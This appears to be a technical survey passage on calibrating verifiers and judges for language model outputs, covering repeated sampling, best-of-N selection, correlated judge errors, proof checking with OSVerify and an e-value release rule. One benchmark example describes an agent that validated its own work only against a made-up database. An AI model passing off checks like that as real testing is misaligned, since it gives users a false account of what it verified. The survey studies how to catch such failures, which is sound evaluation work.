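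This is roughly what happened with the raw scores. Park and colleagues set C to 0.99, allowed at most 64 attempts and kept the candidate with the highest original score. On MATH500, using the raw scores led to an average of about one attempt per problem, so accuracy stayed at the single-attempt level. For Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy was 23%, compared with 48% for all 64 attempts. Using the calibrated 10% quantile led to about 41 attempts and 46% accuracy. For Qwen-2.5-7B, 15 attempts gave 84% accuracy, compared with 85% for all 64.

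On AIME, the calibrated rule required more than 90% of the full budget for every generator, so it saved little. R1-Qwen-7B still fell from 27% with 64 attempts to 18% with slightly fewer, although the 27% is noisy because there were only 60 problems.

The target C is the chance that at least one attempt is right. It equals the accuracy of the released answer only if the verifier always picks a right answer when there is one. The rule also allocates the most attempts to the problems the generator is least likely to solve, where a fallible verifier has the most wrong answers it could accept. Park and colleagues mention answering "I don't know" when p is very low, but in their experiments they gave the hardest problems the maximum budget.

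### Predicting the whole distribution

If the three quantiles are trained separately, a developer who later wants the 25% quantile must retrain the model. The predicted 60% quantile can also come out below the predicted 50% quantile, which is impossible for real quantiles. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids both problems by learning all the quantiles at once.

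Their method uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. For distributions of a single number, the plan with the least movement keeps points in order, so the resulting map is a quantile function. Ma and colleagues represent this map as the slope of a neural network that is convex, or bowl-shaped, in the number it transports. The slope of a convex function never decreases, so the quantiles cannot cross. The network also takes the process reward model's internal state as input, so the distribution can differ between partial solutions.

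The number of attempts a problem needs depends on the full distribution of p, not just its average. If p is known to be 0.5, 7 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one right answer. If p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but reaching 99% takes 38 attempts, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the case where p is 0.1. Ma and colleagues therefore average the chance of success over the whole predicted distribution instead of using one value of p.

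With the Qwen process reward model, their method cut the expected calibration error by an average of 70% on MATH500 and 52% on AIME. A simple quantile regression on the same internal states reduced it by 47% and 25%. That baseline is weaker than the retraining Park and colleagues used, so the comparison doesn't show whether their method or the retraining is better. The MATH500 figures also include problems from the training data. On AIME, the error for R1-Qwen-7B was still 42 points after the improvement.

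The method can also increase the error. With Math-Shepherd, an older process reward model, the average error on AIME rose by 48%. For R1-Llama-8B, it rose from 22 to 54 points.

### From 86% to 52%

Even a perfectly calibrated score can mislead once the generator makes several attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 0.8 probability of being correct on half of all tasks, and the generator never succeeds on the other half. The verifier gives a high score to 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, whatever the task.

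With one attempt per task, right candidates with high scores make up 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36% of all attempts. Wrong candidates with high scores make up 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1% from the solvable tasks and 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% from the unsolvable ones. So 42% of candidates score high, and 36/42, or 86%, of those are right. A recalibrated verifier would report 0.86 for a high score, which is correct for single attempts.

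Suppose the generator can now try up to 20 times, and we release the first candidate with a high score. On a solvable task, each attempt has a 72% chance of a right release and a 2% chance of a wrong one, so a release within 20 attempts is almost certain and is right 97% of the time (72/74). On an unsolvable task, each attempt has a 10% chance of a high score, so the chance of at least one in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Out of 1,000 tasks, the 500 solvable ones yield about 486 right answers and 14 wrong ones, and the 500 unsolvable ones yield about 439 wrong answers. Of the 939 released answers, 52% are right.

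| Attempt number | Chance that a first high score at this attempt is right | Share of released answers that are right if this is the last attempt allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 86% |
| 2 | 66% | 81% |
| 3 | 37% | 76% |
| 5 | 5% | 69% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 59% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 52% |

The verifier works as well at the twentieth attempt as at the first. On any single task, the accuracy of released answers is the same for every number of attempts, as with the ceiling in code resampling. But the mix of tasks changes as attempts continue. The figure of 0.86 is an average over tasks and assumes that 88% of high scores come from solvable tasks. Nearly all solvable tasks finish within three attempts. The unsolvable ones stay in the loop and have more chances to pass, until they account for almost half of all releases.

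More calibration data of the same kind would not help, because 0.86 is already the correct probability for the cases the data cover. The missing information is the history of the run. The chance that a task is solvable is 50% before the first attempt, 22% after one low score, and 8% after two. This is why a high score on the third attempt indicates a right answer only 37% of the time. Stopping after two attempts would reduce right releases only from 49% of tasks to 45%, and would cut wrong releases from 45% to 11%.

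### The same effect in real verifiers

Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for best-of-N in *StartLux-Decision*. When their 9-billion-parameter verifier gave single answers a probability between 80% and 90%, 92% were right, so it was slightly underconfident. Among answers in the same probability range that had been selected as the best of 32, only 78% were right. After ordinary recalibration on single answers, scores for the best of 16 answers were overconfident in 111 of 113 generator-verifier pairs.

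Picking the highest-scoring candidate selects partly for luck, which explains some of the drop. Zhuang and colleagues point out that the losing scores also carry information about the task. A winning score of 0.85 is less convincing when the other 31 candidates scored around 0.1, because the task is probably hard for the generator.

Thresholds fail in the same way as probabilities. For a target error rate of 5%, Zhuang and colleagues chose thresholds with a statistical test on single answers, then applied them to the winners of best-of-16. The observed error exceeded the target in 44 of 67 pairings. When they ran the test on winners instead, the error exceeded the target in none. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) reports a similar pattern for reasoning traces, where selecting from more candidates raised one verifier's error among accepted answers from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target. The correction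 is again to calibrate on answers selected in the same way.

Calibrating on selected answers makes average confidence match accuracy, but in the example above it would only replace 0.86 with 0.52. The calibration must also use the rest of the run to distinguish a first-attempt success from a tenth-attempt fluke. For best-of-N, Zhuang and colleagues predict correctness from the winner's score, the average score of all the candidates and their number, then apply isotonic regression. Across 184 settings, including systems that pass uncertain cases to further reasoning or a larger model, calibration of this kind reduced the largest gap between confidence and accuracy from 20.5 points to at most 2.7. On unfamiliar datasets, overconfidence of up to 6.1 points remained.

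*Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (Liang and Kawaguchi, 2026) uses the history to decide whether to continue. Its system starts with four candidates and can go up to 48. At each stage it estimates separate probabilities of success for releasing the candidate the verifier scored highest, releasing the most common answer and sampling more, based on the scores, the agreement among candidates and the budget already spent. Calibration reduced the error of the three estimates from 6–8 points to 2–4. The system was about as accurate on MATH and AIME problems as a majority vote over 32 candidates, and used 30% less compute. However, it cannot abstain, even when a task is unsolvable.

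### Scoring all the candidates together

In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) build the comparison into the verifier. Their Multi-Sequence Verifier takes all N candidates for a task at once and returns a probability for each. Its input is the generator's internal state as it writes each final answer. A single transformer layer, the standard building block of language models, combines this information in parallel across all candidates, within each candidate, and among candidates whose answers are mathematically equivalent. The verifier also receives the share of candidates that agree with each answer, and it gives equivalent answers the same probability.

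Kim and colleagues trained the joint verifier on 64 solutions to each of 224 problems, all generated by a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. To check whether any gain came from comparing candidates, they also trained the same architecture on one candidate at a time. That version did no better than a probe, a two-layer network that scores each answer alone. On AIME problems, the joint verifier's Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, was roughly half the probe's. On AMC12, an easier competition, using the joint verifier to pick the best of 64 candidates gave 58.7% accuracy, against 55.2% for the best verifier that scored candidates separately.

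Counting votes is a cruder way to use the other candidates, and it can rank a wrong answer above the right one. On one problem from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad questions, only one of 16 solutions was right. The probe ranked it first, but adding up the scores of matching answers put it below a wrong answer with more votes. The joint verifier learns from data how much weight to give agreement. Kim and colleagues tested both methods using a coin flip, instead of the usual program, to decide which answers match. The joint verifier's accuracy on Omni-MATH fell from 34.8% to 33.6% after it was retrained with the coin flip, while the accuracy of weighted voting with the probe fell from 32.1% to 24.6%.

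Their measurements on Omni-MATH also show that the probe's calibration error on the answer it selected rose with the number of candidates, from 12 points with one to 23 with four, 33 with 16 and 42 with 64. For joint verifiers trained on groups of the matching size, the error was 17 points with four candidates, 18 with 16 and 13 with 64.

A second version scores intermediate answers while the generator is still writing and stops all the solutions as soon as one answer's probability crosses a threshold. On MATH problems with 64 parallel solutions, it matched the probe's best accuracy in 199 seconds instead of 575.

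Joint scoring needs enough candidates to compare. With four, the joint verifier selected answers no better than the alternatives did, and clear gains began at 16. Joint scoring also needs access to the generator's internal states, which companies that sell models as a service don't usually provide. Kim and colleagues tested it only on mathematics.

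## Judging one proof many times

Mathematical proofs written in ordinary language are the main case where a verifier scores one candidate many times. No test suite can check them, and translating them into a form a proof checker accepts takes a lot of work, so a language model has to judge whether each proof holds. Its verdict varies from call to call, so developers often call it several times and combine the results.

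### Random error and shared bias

Suppose a proof deserves the score q and the judge's k-th call returns q + b + e_k. The random error e_k differs from call to call and averages zero. The bias b is the judge's systematic error on this proof, which all the calls share. If the random errors are independent with variance σ², the average of K calls has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/K.

More calls reduce only the second term. With b = 0.15 and σ = 0.2, the typical error falls from 0.25 with one call to 0.16 with 16, and no number of calls brings it below 0.15.

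Majority voting can make a bias worse. If a judge overlooks a gap in a proof on 80% of calls, a majority vote over five calls passes the flawed proof 94% of the time.

One such bias is a preference for proofs that look right, which raises the score of a wrong proof in the right style on every call. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved judges' results on proofs but not their precision on problems with a final answer. They concluded that current models often reward style or procedure instead of mathematical validity.

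Shared bias also makes it unsafe to multiply evidence across calls. If one pass multiplies the odds of correctness by 4.5, as in the earlier example, ten passes on the same proof would multiply them by about 3.4 million if they were independent. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same proof, the correct multiplier is still 4.5. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) adds up evidence from repeated judgments in a similar way to rank candidates, and describes the sum as a heuristic with no probabilistic guarantee because the judgments may be dependent.

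### Averaging over score tokens

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, measured how much repetition helps. Their method first extracts more information from each call. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. A standard judge reports only the most probable score, whereas their verifier takes the average of all the possible scores, weighted by probability:

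score = Σ p(v) · φ(v),

where v runs over the score tokens, p(v) is the token's probability and φ(v) is the number it stands for. Suppose the model gives one candidate a 55% chance of a 4 and a 45% chance of a 5, and gives another a 95% chance of a 4 and a 5% chance of a 3. A standard judge scores both 4. The weighted averages are 4.45 and 3.95, so the verifier can rank them. The final score is the mean of these averages over K calls and, optionally, several grading criteria.

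In one test, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. The correct run compared the new query's output with the original's on the real database, while the failed run checked the new query only on a database the agent had made up. Over 100 repetitions, a standard judge with a five-point scale tied the two runs 88 times. Weighted averages on the same scale ranked the correct run first 69 times, and a 20-point scale raised this to 77. Averaging many calls would probably rank this pair correctly because the scores favor the correct run on average, but it would make the wrong ranking more certain for any pair where they favor the wrong run.

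Kwok and colleagues tested the method on runs from Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier. They measured accuracy as how often a successful run scored higher than a failed run on the same task. Accuracy rose from 74.7% with one evaluation to only 77.5% with 16, and they attribute the diminishing returns to correlated biases on harder examples.

Asking the verifier about three separate criteria helped about as much as asking it the same question 16 times. The criteria were whether the run met the task's requirements, whether its output had the expected form, and whether its logs were free of errors. Each criterion alone gave an accuracy between 75.2% and 76.4%, and the three together gave 78.3%.

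### How many votes the repetitions are worth

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured how strongly a judge's errors depend on one another in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. Their measure, ρ, is 0 if errors in repeated votes are independent and 1 if all votes on a question are right or wrong together. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately misleading comparisons between two answers, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and about 0.7 for the MiniMax judges. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of comparisons with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

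A formula from survey statistics converts this correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.95, 16 votes are worth 1.05 independent ones. With ρ = 0.7 they are worth 1.4, and adding more votes could never raise that above 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

Using different models as judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items and its best member on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of this quality would almost never agree on a wrong answer. The correct label for each item was the majority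 view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the models' errors are debatable. Flaws in a proof are less debatable, but nothing in the experiment suggests that different models would miss different flaws.

### Voting rules for proofs

A single judgment is often unlikely to find a mistake in a long proof, so a pessimistic rule rejects the proof if any one of several judgments finds an error. If each judgment has an independent 20% chance of finding a flaw, 16 judgments have a 97% chance of finding it at least once. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reports that this approach improved steadily with more judgments, while majority voting was almost useless for finding errors.

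The pessimistic rule works only if false alarms are very rare. If a judge wrongly faults a valid proof on 5% of independent calls, the rule will reject that proof 56% of the time with 16 calls. An optimistic rule, which rejects a proof only if every judgment does, will accept a flawed proof if even one call misses the flaw. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found a similar trade-off, with unanimous voting giving higher precision and majority voting higher recall. Changing the rule changes which errors the system makes but adds no information to the votes.

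### Proposing errors and then checking them

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe OSVerify, a system that changes the question instead of the voting rule. They built it for research problems where AI systems propose more proofs than experts can read. Valid proofs are rare there, so a verifier that rejects everything is highly accurate but useless. They aim to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while rejecting at most a small share, τ, of the valid ones. Experts then read whatever passes.

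The system separates finding errors from judging them, on the hypothesis that checking a specific objection is easier than searching a whole proof for something wrong. An error proposer first reads the full proof and lists possible errors. It then splits the proof into two consecutive parts, splits each of those in two, and looks for errors in every part. With two rounds of splitting, it examines up to seven overlapping pieces. The model always sees the whole proof, because a step out of context can look wrong when it isn't.

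An error validator then receives the problem, the proof and one proposed error. It classifies the error as unreal, real but minor, or substantial enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify runs the validator 16 times on each proposed error and uses the share of "substantial" verdicts to estimate the probability that the error is fatal. The proof's rejection score is the highest of these estimates, or zero if the proposer found no errors. The system rejects the proof if the score reaches a threshold.

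For example, suppose the proposer lists three errors, and the validator calls them substantial in 1, 3 and 14 of 16 votes. The rejection score is the highest share, 14/16, or 0.875. Averaging would lower it to 0.375, because two harmless objections would offset one that is probably fatal. But taking the maximum means that each extra objection makes a valid proof more likely to be rejected. If each of ten unfounded objections had an independent 2% chance of reaching the threshold, a valid proof would fail about 18% of the time. The developer should therefore set the threshold using scores for whole proofs, not for single objections.

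Nie and colleagues tested their hypothesis with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, on research-level proofs. They measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen bad item scores worse than a randomly chosen good one. This chance was 0.68 when the model judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors. A stronger model supplied the labels for the proposed errors, so the 0.90 partly measures agreement between two models.

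Repeated validation can't remove shared bias. If the proposer never lists the fatal error, or the validator consistently rates it as minor, extra votes don't help. OSVerify also searches more widely for errors, which gives it more chances to find the fatal one.

### Results at 5% false rejection

The experiments used three collections of proofs with known labels. Putnam100 has 58 invalid and 50 valid solutions to problems from the Putnam, an American university competition. Hard2Verify has 163 invalid and 37 valid solutions to competition-style problems. FirstProof-Eval has 59 invalid and 35 valid solutions to 20 problems from mathematicians' own research. The verifiers had no reference solutions or formal proof checker. Nie and colleagues chose weak models to imitate problems beyond a verifier's ability.

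The table gives the percentage of invalid proofs that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. Voting judges the whole proof 16 times and rejects it if the share of negative verdicts reaches a threshold.

| Model and method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, one judgment | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, voting | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
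| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |
| gpt-5-mini, one judgment | 0 | 66.3 | 0 |
| gpt-5-mini, voting | 58.1 | 82.9 | 42.6 |
| gpt-5-mini, OSVerify | 82.9 | 85.7 | 60.0 |

A zero means that the method rejected more valid proofs than the limit allowed, so the only permitted policy was to pass every proof. The pessimistic rule scored zero on Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval with both models, even at the 10% limit. With gpt-oss-120b, the optimistic rule met the 5% limit but rejected only 19.7% of invalid proofs on Putnam100 and 29.8% on FirstProof-Eval.

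Extra votes on whole proofs did not close the gap. With gpt-oss-120b, going from 16 to 64 judgments lowered the share of invalid proofs rejected from 41.4% to 39.7% on Putnam100 and left it at 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval. (These figures differ slightly from those in the table because they come from one fixed sequence of judgments.) OSVerify also rejected more invalid proofs than voting when both used the same number of tokens, so more computation alone does not explain its advantage.

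Repetition was more useful inside OSVerify when the limit on false rejections was very strict. With no false rejections allowed on FirstProof-Eval, increasing the votes on each proposed error from 10 to 30 raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 38.7% to 56.5% with gpt-oss-120b. The threshold has to lie above the score of every valid proof, so one valid proof with an unluckily high score can raise it and let more invalid proofs through. More votes make such scores less likely.

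Nie and colleagues trained the validator with reinforcement learning on 1,687 objections to proofs. Every objection to a valid proof counted as a false alarm. An objection to an invalid proof counted as substantial only if at least three of five judgments, made with access to the reference answer, found it substantial. Skipping this check lowered the result on Putnam100 from 89.6% to 84.8%, because objections to an invalid proof can also be mistaken.

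Several features of the data make the results less certain. All the valid solutions in Putnam100 are official ones and all the invalid ones come from AI models, so the two groups differ in style as well as validity. In Hard2Verify, Nie and colleagues relabelled as invalid five of the 42 solutions originally labelled valid, after finding faults that the first expert annotators had missed. Another expert confirmed the changes. One of the five solutions assumed that a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, must consist of parallel strips. A square with one rectangle across the top and two side by side below is a counterexample. The relabelling affects the comparison because a verifier that rejected these five proofs would have exceeded the 5% limit under the old labels.

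Most importantly, the researchers chose the thresholds using the test proofs. For each method and limit, they tried every threshold and reported the best result that met the limit. The table therefore shows how well the scores could separate these particular proofs, whereas a developer has to choose a threshold before seeing new proofs.

### Setting the threshold on other proofs

Nie and colleagues also ran a held-out test with gpt-oss-120b. They scored 100 valid Putnam solutions to problems that aren't in Putnam100 and used the k-th lowest score as the threshold. The system rejects a new proof only if its score is higher than the threshold. They chose k to give at least 90% confidence that the rule would reject no more than 5% of valid proofs.

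To see how k follows, consider the score that 95% of all valid proofs fall below. The threshold is too low only if at least k of the 100 calibration scores also fall below it. Each does so with probability 0.95, so k must be the smallest number for which

Σ C(100, j) · 0.95^j · 0.05^(100−j) ≤ 0.10, with j running from k to 100.

The chance that at least 98 of the 100 valid proofs score below the 95th percentile of the score distribution for valid proofs is 11.8%, which is too high. The chance that at least 99 do is 3.7%, so k = 99 and the threshold is the second-highest of the 100 scores.

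Under voting, that score was 16 out of 16. The judge had unanimously rejected at least two valid proofs, and no new proof could score higher than 16, so voting rejected none of the 58 invalid proofs in Putnam100. Under OSVerify, the rule rejected proofs that scored 16 out of 16. It rejected 45 of the 58 invalid proofs (78%) and 2 of the 50 valid ones.

The difference between 0 and 45 is partly due to the coarse scale, on which a single vote can determine whether a method rejects anything. With a limit of 10%, k is 95, and both methods reject proofs that score at least 15. Voting then rejected 17 invalid proofs and OSVerify rejected 47, which is still a large difference.

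The guarantee covers false rejections only, and only for valid proofs that resemble the calibration ones. Official competition solutions are short and polished, and a correct but untidy research proof might attract far more objections. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the system will catch any given share of invalid proofs, because it sets the threshold without using any.

### The cost of expert review

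Let p be the share of candidates that are valid, r the share of invalid proofs that the verifier rejects and m the share of valid proofs that it rejects. The average number of proofs that experts must read for each valid one the verifier keeps is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − m)).

Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate proofs are valid, and the verifier performs as it did on FirstProof-Eval with gpt-oss-120b and rejects exactly 5% of valid proofs. On average, 47.5 valid proofs pass. Under voting, 609 of the 950 invalid proofs (64.1%) also pass, so experts read about 656 proofs, or 13.8 for each valid proof kept. Under OSVerify, 399 invalid proofs pass, and experts read 9.4 proofs for each valid one kept. With no verifier, they would read 20 proofs for each valid one.

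### Passed and correct

Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify, this time with a frontier model, to review 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI, each presenting a claimed solution to a central problem in its area. OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes in every preprint. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal models had missed. The main conclusions still held after revision. Liu (2026), one of OSVerify's developers, lists some of the topics in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, including the Kakeya problem in four dimensions and distances between points in a plane.

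Before revision, these 11 papers were all invalid under the Hard2Verify rule, which requires every step to be right, but all were correct if the only question is whether the main theorem is true. Other errors are harder to repair. OpenAI withdrew three preprints because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A developer therefore has to decide before calibrating whether a repairable mistake should count against a proof. Since all 11 preprints contained mistakes, the review can't show how often OSVerify would fault a flawless paper.

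Proofs can also pass many reviews and still be wrong. Liu describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture in number theory. Twelve rounds of checking by three AI systems found no error in an early draft, but OSVerify then found one and suggested repairs. In another case, OSVerify found a major error in a manuscript on a conjecture in representation theory. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three further AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found a second error that broke the proof. These cases show that repeated reviews can all miss the same mistake, just as a generator can repeat one mistake across many candidates, but OSVerify's developers selected them, so they don't show how often this happens.

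The probability that a passing proof is valid is one divided by the number of reviews per valid proof. In the example with 5% valid candidates, that probability is 7% under voting and 11% under OSVerify. If a system released every proof OSVerify passed, almost nine in ten of the released proofs would be invalid, even though the verifier had met its target of keeping 95% of valid proofs. For 90% of passing proofs to be valid, the verifier would have to reject 99.4% of invalid proofs while keeping 95% of valid ones. OSVerify rejects 58% of invalid proofs, so a pass is a reason to send the proof to an expert, which is how Nie and colleagues intend it to be used.

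## Measuring scores against convincing failures: a release rule that accumulates evidence

Grading the same proof repeatedly adds little evidence. Grading a newly generated candidate each time can add much more, but only if the system first works out how much evidence each score provides. Cho and Sun estimate this by comparing each new score with the scores of wrong candidates that scored high in the past. Their rule multiplies the evidence from successive attempts and releases an answer when the product is large enough. It uses only the scores, so a developer can add it to an existing system without retraining the generator or the verifier.

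### The null hypothesis

The null hypothesis is that the task is infeasible, meaning that this generator and this verifier cannot reach a reliable answer to it. The same task may be feasible for a system with a stronger generator or better tests. Cho and Sun write F = 0 for an infeasible task and F = 1 for a feasible one. They aim to keep the chance of releasing anything on an infeasible task at or below a chosen level α:

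P(release | F = 0) ≤ α.

Because this hypothesis is about the whole run, the rule can multiply evidence from different candidates. The hypothesis also fits the way a search works, because the generator may write several wrong candidates before a right one even on a feasible task. An early failure therefore doesn't mean the system should stop.

### Collecting high-scoring failures

Before deployment, the developer runs the generator on calibration tasks of the same kind, scores every candidate with the verifier, and uses a ground-truth check to identify the wrong ones. For code, this check can be a larger set of hidden tests. The developer then keeps only the highest-scoring wrong candidates, such as the top half. These are the hard negatives, and their scores R₁, …, Rₙ form a fixed pool.

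During a run, the rule turns each new score S_t into a p-value by counting the stored scores that are at least as high:

p_t = (1 + number of stored scores ≥ S_t) / (n + 1).

The 1 in the numerator counts the new score itself, so the p-value is never zero. With a pool of 100 stored scores, a new score above all of them gets a p-value of 1/101, and one that 30 of them match or exceed gets 31/101.

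Keeping the low scorers would make good scores look too impressive. Suppose a developer collects 200 wrong programs. Ten of them pass all 30 visible tests, and about half crash or fail nearly everything. Compared with all 200, a perfect score has a p-value of 11/201, or 0.055. But the tasks that the generator can't solve may produce more convincing failures than this mixture does. If 10% of wrong programs on those tasks get a perfect score, then 10% get a p-value of 0.055, almost twice as many as a valid p-value allows. Compared with only the top 100, a perfect score has a p-value of 11/101, or 0.109, so a 10% rate is acceptable.

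Cho and Sun check a pool by computing p-values for wrong candidates on separate tasks. If the pool is sound, at most 20% of these p-values should be 0.20 or lower, and likewise for other levels. In their coding experiment, 42% of the wrong candidates had p-values of 0.20 or lower when the pool included all failures, compared with 11% when it included only the top 55% of failures. They chose the top 55% because it was the least strict pool that passed. The check used 88 wrong programs from only ten tasks, so it could show that a pool was unsound but couldn't confirm that the chosen pool was sound.

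### Turning each p-value into a bet

The rule converts each p-value into an e-value with the function

f(u) = c · min(u^−η, M).

The exponent η, between 0 and 1, sets how steeply the payoff rises as the p-value falls. The cap M limits the payoff for very small p-values. The constant c makes the integral of f from 0 to 1 equal to 1, so the bet is fair. In their main experiment, Cho and Sun set η to 0.7. They don't state the cap, but their other figures imply an M of about 10, which makes c about 0.406.

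With these values, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the running total by 0.406 × 0.1^−0.7, or 2.03, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.66. A p-value of about 0.28 leaves the total unchanged. No single attempt can multiply the total by more than 4.06.

The cap makes the rule depend less on a single extreme score. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, describe the uncapped version, which for this exponent is 0.3 · u^−0.7. With a pool of 170 scores, one score above all of them would multiply the total by 11 under the uncapped bet, enough for release at α = 0.10 after a single attempt. The capped bet increases the total less for such a score and more for ordinary scores, so a p-value of 0.15 multiplies the total by 1.53 instead of 1.13. Ramdas and Wang also note that functions that give smaller e-values for tiny p-values can be useful when a test multiplies many e-values.

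The running total starts at 1, and after t attempts it is

E_t = f(p₁) × f(p₂) × … × f(p_t).

The rule releases the current candidate as soon as E_t reaches 1/α, and abstains if this hasn't happened by the last attempt. The developer may change the betting function during a run, as long as the choice depends only on earlier scores. *Online monotone density estimation and log-optimal calibration* (2026) develops ways to learn the function from earlier p-values.

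The table applies this bet to the 200 wrong programs above, ten of which had perfect scores. It shows how the value of a perfect score changes as the developer keeps fewer of the wrong programs. Here α = 0.10, so the threshold is 10.

| Stored scores | P-value of a perfect score | Total multiplied by | Perfect scores in a row needed for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0.055 | 3.10 | 3 |
| Top 100 | 0.109 | 1.92 | 4 |
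| Top 50 | 0.216 | 1.19 | 14 |
| Top 30 | 0.355 | 0.84 | never |

With the top 100, a rule that required a single p-value of 0.10 or less would never release anything, but the accumulating rule can release an answer at the fourth attempt. With the top 50, a system limited to ten attempts always abstains, and with the top 30, every perfect score counts against release. A stricter pool therefore makes the p-values safer, but if it is too strict, the scores can no longer distinguish right candidates from wrong ones.

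### The dominance assumption

The guarantee rests on one assumption about infeasible tasks. Whatever has happened in the run so far, the next score must be no more likely to reach any given level than a random score from the pool. In symbols, for every attempt t and every level s,

P(S_t ≥ s | the run up to attempt t − 1, the pool, F = 0) ≤ (number of stored scores ≥ s) / n.

Cho and Sun call this failure-side calibration dominance. It is one-sided, so wrong candidates in the run may score lower than the pool by any margin. It also avoids two stronger requirements. A likelihood ratio would need the probability of every score on feasible and infeasible tasks, given the history, and nobody knows those probabilities. The usual argument for rank-based p-values needs the new score to be exchangeable with the stored ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Exchangeability fails when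 the generator revises its work using the verifier's feedback.

The assumption is demanding because it must hold "whatever has happened in the run so far". It fails if, for example, every wrong program passes all the visible tests on 10% of infeasible tasks and none does on the other 90%. Over all infeasible tasks, 10% of wrong programs would get a perfect score, the same share as in the pool of the top 100, so a check on separate tasks would not detect the problem. But once the first program in a run gets a perfect score, the next is certain to get one too, while the assumption allows only a 10% chance. Five perfect scores in a row take the total above 20, so at α = 0.05 the rule would release a wrong answer on 10% of infeasible tasks, twice the guaranteed limit.

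Two papers give good reason to expect some dependence of this kind. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examines GRPO, a training method in which a model makes several attempts at each prompt. With a small Qwen model, the verifier's errors on attempts at the same prompt correlated at 0.53, which makes eight attempts worth about 1.7 independent ones. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses a similar effect when one candidate faces several checks. The wrong candidates that pass the early checks are those most able to fool the verifier, so passing later checks adds less and less evidence.

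Showing the generator its earlier attempts can strengthen the dependence. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models one or two failed solutions before asking for a new one. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points, though less for the strongest models. In a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, the new solutions were also closer in structure to the failed ones than were solutions written from scratch, even when the models were told that the earlier solution was wrong. Similar mistakes are likely to get similar scores, so one high-scoring wrong candidate makes another more likely.

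A developer who trusts that each p-value is valid on its own, but not that it is valid given the history, could average the e-values instead of multiplying them. Vovk and Wang prove that the average of a fixed number of e-values is still an e-value, however they depend on one another. But the average can't exceed the largest e-value, here 4.06, so it would never reach the threshold of 10. Multiplying lets moderate evidence build up, but it requires each p-value to be valid given the history.

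Dominance must also hold for the pool that the developer actually collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that a p-value based on ranks is normally valid only on average over all the reference sets a researcher might have collected, and an unlucky set can make every later p-value too small. Combining many p-values from one set makes the problem worse. In the paper's analysis of Fisher's method, which multiplies p-values, a nominal error rate of 5% becomes 20.5% when there are three times as many tests as stored scores. Combining p-values from ten attempts against a pool of 100 would inflate the error rate only slightly, but a deployed system uses the same pool for every task, so an unlucky pool raises the risk on all of them.

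### Why the rule limits false releases

The proof first shows that dominance makes each p-value valid. Suppose the pool has 100 scores and the task is infeasible. For the p-value to be 0.05 or less, at most four stored scores can be at least as high as the new one, because five would give a p-value of 6/101, or 0.059. The new score must therefore be higher than the fifth-highest stored score. At most four stored scores are higher than that, so dominance limits the chance of such a p-value to 4 in 100, which is below 5%.

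In general, a p-value is at most u only when at most k stored scores are as high as the new one, where k is (n + 1)u − 1 rounded down. The chance of this is at most k/n, which is never more than u. This bound holds given the history because dominance does. *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (2024) states the general principle that p-values valid given the past become e-values valid given the past. Each factor f(p_t) then averages at most 1 on an infeasible task, so the running total is an e-process. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

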